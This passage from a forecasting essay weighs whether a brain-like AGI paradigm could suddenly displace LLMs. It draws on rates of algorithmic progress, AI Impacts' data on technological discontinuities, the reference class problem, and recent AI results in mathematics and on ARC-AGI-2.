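| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software better tuned to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
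| Together | 600 |

A commenter on the first version of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* disputed his narrow definition of algorithmic progress, arguing that training on human feedback and on problems with checkable answers should count too, because it lets a small model match a much larger one that lacks it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post republished by the AI safety organisation MIRI, gives a far higher rate for "catch-up" progress, the fall in the computation needed to match what an earlier model could do. It forecasts about a 20-fold improvement of this kind over the following year, with a range of 2 to 200. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, treats gains that grow with scale as only weak evidence against extrapolating from past algorithmic progress.

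The narrow definition probably leaves out too much for the dispute about brain-like AGI. Better data, longer inputs and reinforcement learning took many people years of work, whether or not they count as algorithms. If a brain-like system needed similar work on its goals, training environment and software, 30 person-years would be far too few. Byrnes argues that it wouldn't, because its abilities wouldn't come from collected training data and its training runs would be cheap enough for researchers to test ideas quickly. But both reasons assume that he is right about how the brain works, so they don't add much support for a sudden leap. He himself says that the comparison with LLMs isn't very strong evidence either way.

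### Sudden jumps in other technologies

No AI displacement involved such a large leap, so it makes sense to check how often other technologies made one. AI Impacts, a research group, measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record normally improves by 2 units a year and one invention raises it by 200, that is a jump of 100 years. The group calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large.

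AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covered 38 trends. Twenty had at least one moderate or large jump, and 15 had a large one. There were 88 jumps of either size, 39 of them large, but whether many of them count as jumps depends on how one draws the earlier trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted only ten events that were both large and clear departures from the trend.

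These frequencies are too high for technology in general. AI Impacts (2015) says it chose trends it thought might contain large jumps, so its counts are at best a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guesses that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That makes 4 in 50, or 8 percent, compared with 32 percent of the trends AI Impacts studied. Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs in potentially very profitable technologies are rare, but notes that some simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, arrived surprisingly late.

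The leap he predicts may not even count as a large jump, because AI Impacts compares each jump with the earlier trend, and AI has been improving fast. If the new method cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 1,000, the number of years of ordinary progress this represents would be ln 1,000 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement factor.

| Estimate of ordinary progress | Yearly improvement | Years of progress in a 1,000-fold gain |
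|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, core algorithms only | 1.3 times | 26 |
| Epoch AI, halving every eight months | 2.8 times | 7 |
| The post that MIRI republished | 20 times | 2 |

This is a moderate jump only at Byrnes's own rate; at the other two, it falls below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The calculation understates his claim, since he expects the new system to do things that LLMs can't do however much computation they use. Still, an 8 percent base rate from slower technologies doesn't apply directly to a field that can make a thousandfold gain within a decade.

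### The reference class problem

Brain-like AGI fits several reference classes, and the evidence doesn't show which is the right one. Its arrival would be a displacement in AI, of which there have been three in 70 years. It would also be a predicted replacement, and none of the three closed predictions of a replacement came true. It would come from brain research, whose earlier programmes mostly disappointed. It might also be a technological jump, a class with a frequency of 8 or 32 percent.

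Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that it arises for all the main accounts of probability, not only for those that define probability as a frequency, as is often assumed. He responded by treating conditional probability as basic. On this view, LLMs have one probability of losing their place given the record of AI displacements, and another given the record of brain-inspired research. Both can be correct, but a forecaster who knows that both descriptions apply still has to decide which number to act on.

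Using all the available information to describe the case doesn't solve the problem. "A brain-like challenger to an incumbent backed by hundreds of billions of dollars" describes it better than "a challenger", but no past case fits that description, so we can't calculate a frequency.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, complained in 2021 that people used the term "outside view" too loosely. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, as in Kahneman's story about writing a textbook. People had begun to use it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and dismissing ideas that sounded strange, giving all of these the authority of the original method. He advised them to name the method they were using. By that standard, Byrnes's seven years and the writer's 41 are not base rates, because each comes from one chosen example.

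It seems reasonable to use different reference classes for different parts of the forecast. Past AI displacements are the closest guide to how fast researchers would switch, and other technologies give at least some evidence about the size of the leap. The date of the discovery is the hardest part to forecast, since three displacements give only a rough rate at which successors of any kind appear.

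### How the present differs from past cases

Companies have invested far more in LLMs than anyone had in earlier dominant methods, and LLMs are still improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed it to reasoning models. In image recognition and translation, the older methods had nearly stalled before deep networks passed them. A challenger to LLMs therefore has to catch up with a method that is still improving. But recurrent networks were also still improving when transformers replaced them.

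The performance that a new paradigm would have to beat is rising quickly. In October 2025, the writer argued that LLMs would fail a rigorous Turing test, citing ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which the best AI systems then scored under 30 percent. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 95.8 percent.

AI systems can now also do original research, which no earlier incumbent could. Byrnes expected LLMs to help in the search for a new paradigm only as other software tools do. He gave the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, as an example of a famous problem with a large prize that can stay unsolved for a very long time. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had made progress on a related problem.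 Three months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude's help. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion. In September, an internal OpenAI model had settled another of the prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes.

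Byrnes's general point still holds, since a problem can go unsolved for 167 years and then be solved within months. He had also suggested that a hard problem may have a simple answer, but this proof runs to about 17 million lines of code. The bigger problem for his argument is that LLMs now look like more than ordinary tools. However, a computer can check a proof step by step, while a new learning algorithm has to be tested by experiment, and nobody knows exactly what to look for. So these results make it more likely that LLMs will speed up the search for their successor, but don't show that they can find it. Byrnes's estimate of 5 to 25 years doesn't allow for much help of this kind.

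A new paradigm would also start with better software and more expertise. Byrnes mentioned the frameworks PyTorch and JAX, and the many experts in running large computations in parallel. Another participant in the forum discussion objected that developers have tuned these tools for today's methods, so a different paradigm would run into new bottlenecks. Byrnes replied that some tools carry over, and that people already use JAX for calculations unrelated to deep learning. Software built for cloud computing later helped deep learning in the same way. How much a brain-like method would gain depends on whether it suits graphics processors, as the transformer did.

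The largest difference from earlier cases is that LLMs might reach the goal first. In those cases, a challenger could be decades late and still win. Neural networks could return in 2012 because image recognition was still unsolved. If LLMs become superintelligent, a brain-like method that matures ten years later may be too late to displace them, or LLMs may develop it themselves. Past displacement rates don't reflect this possibility, and the race calculation includes it only through a separate guess about LLMs. Byrnes's dates leave it out because he assumes that LLMs will never reach the goal. Anyone less sure of that should give brain-like AGI a smaller chance of coming first than he does.
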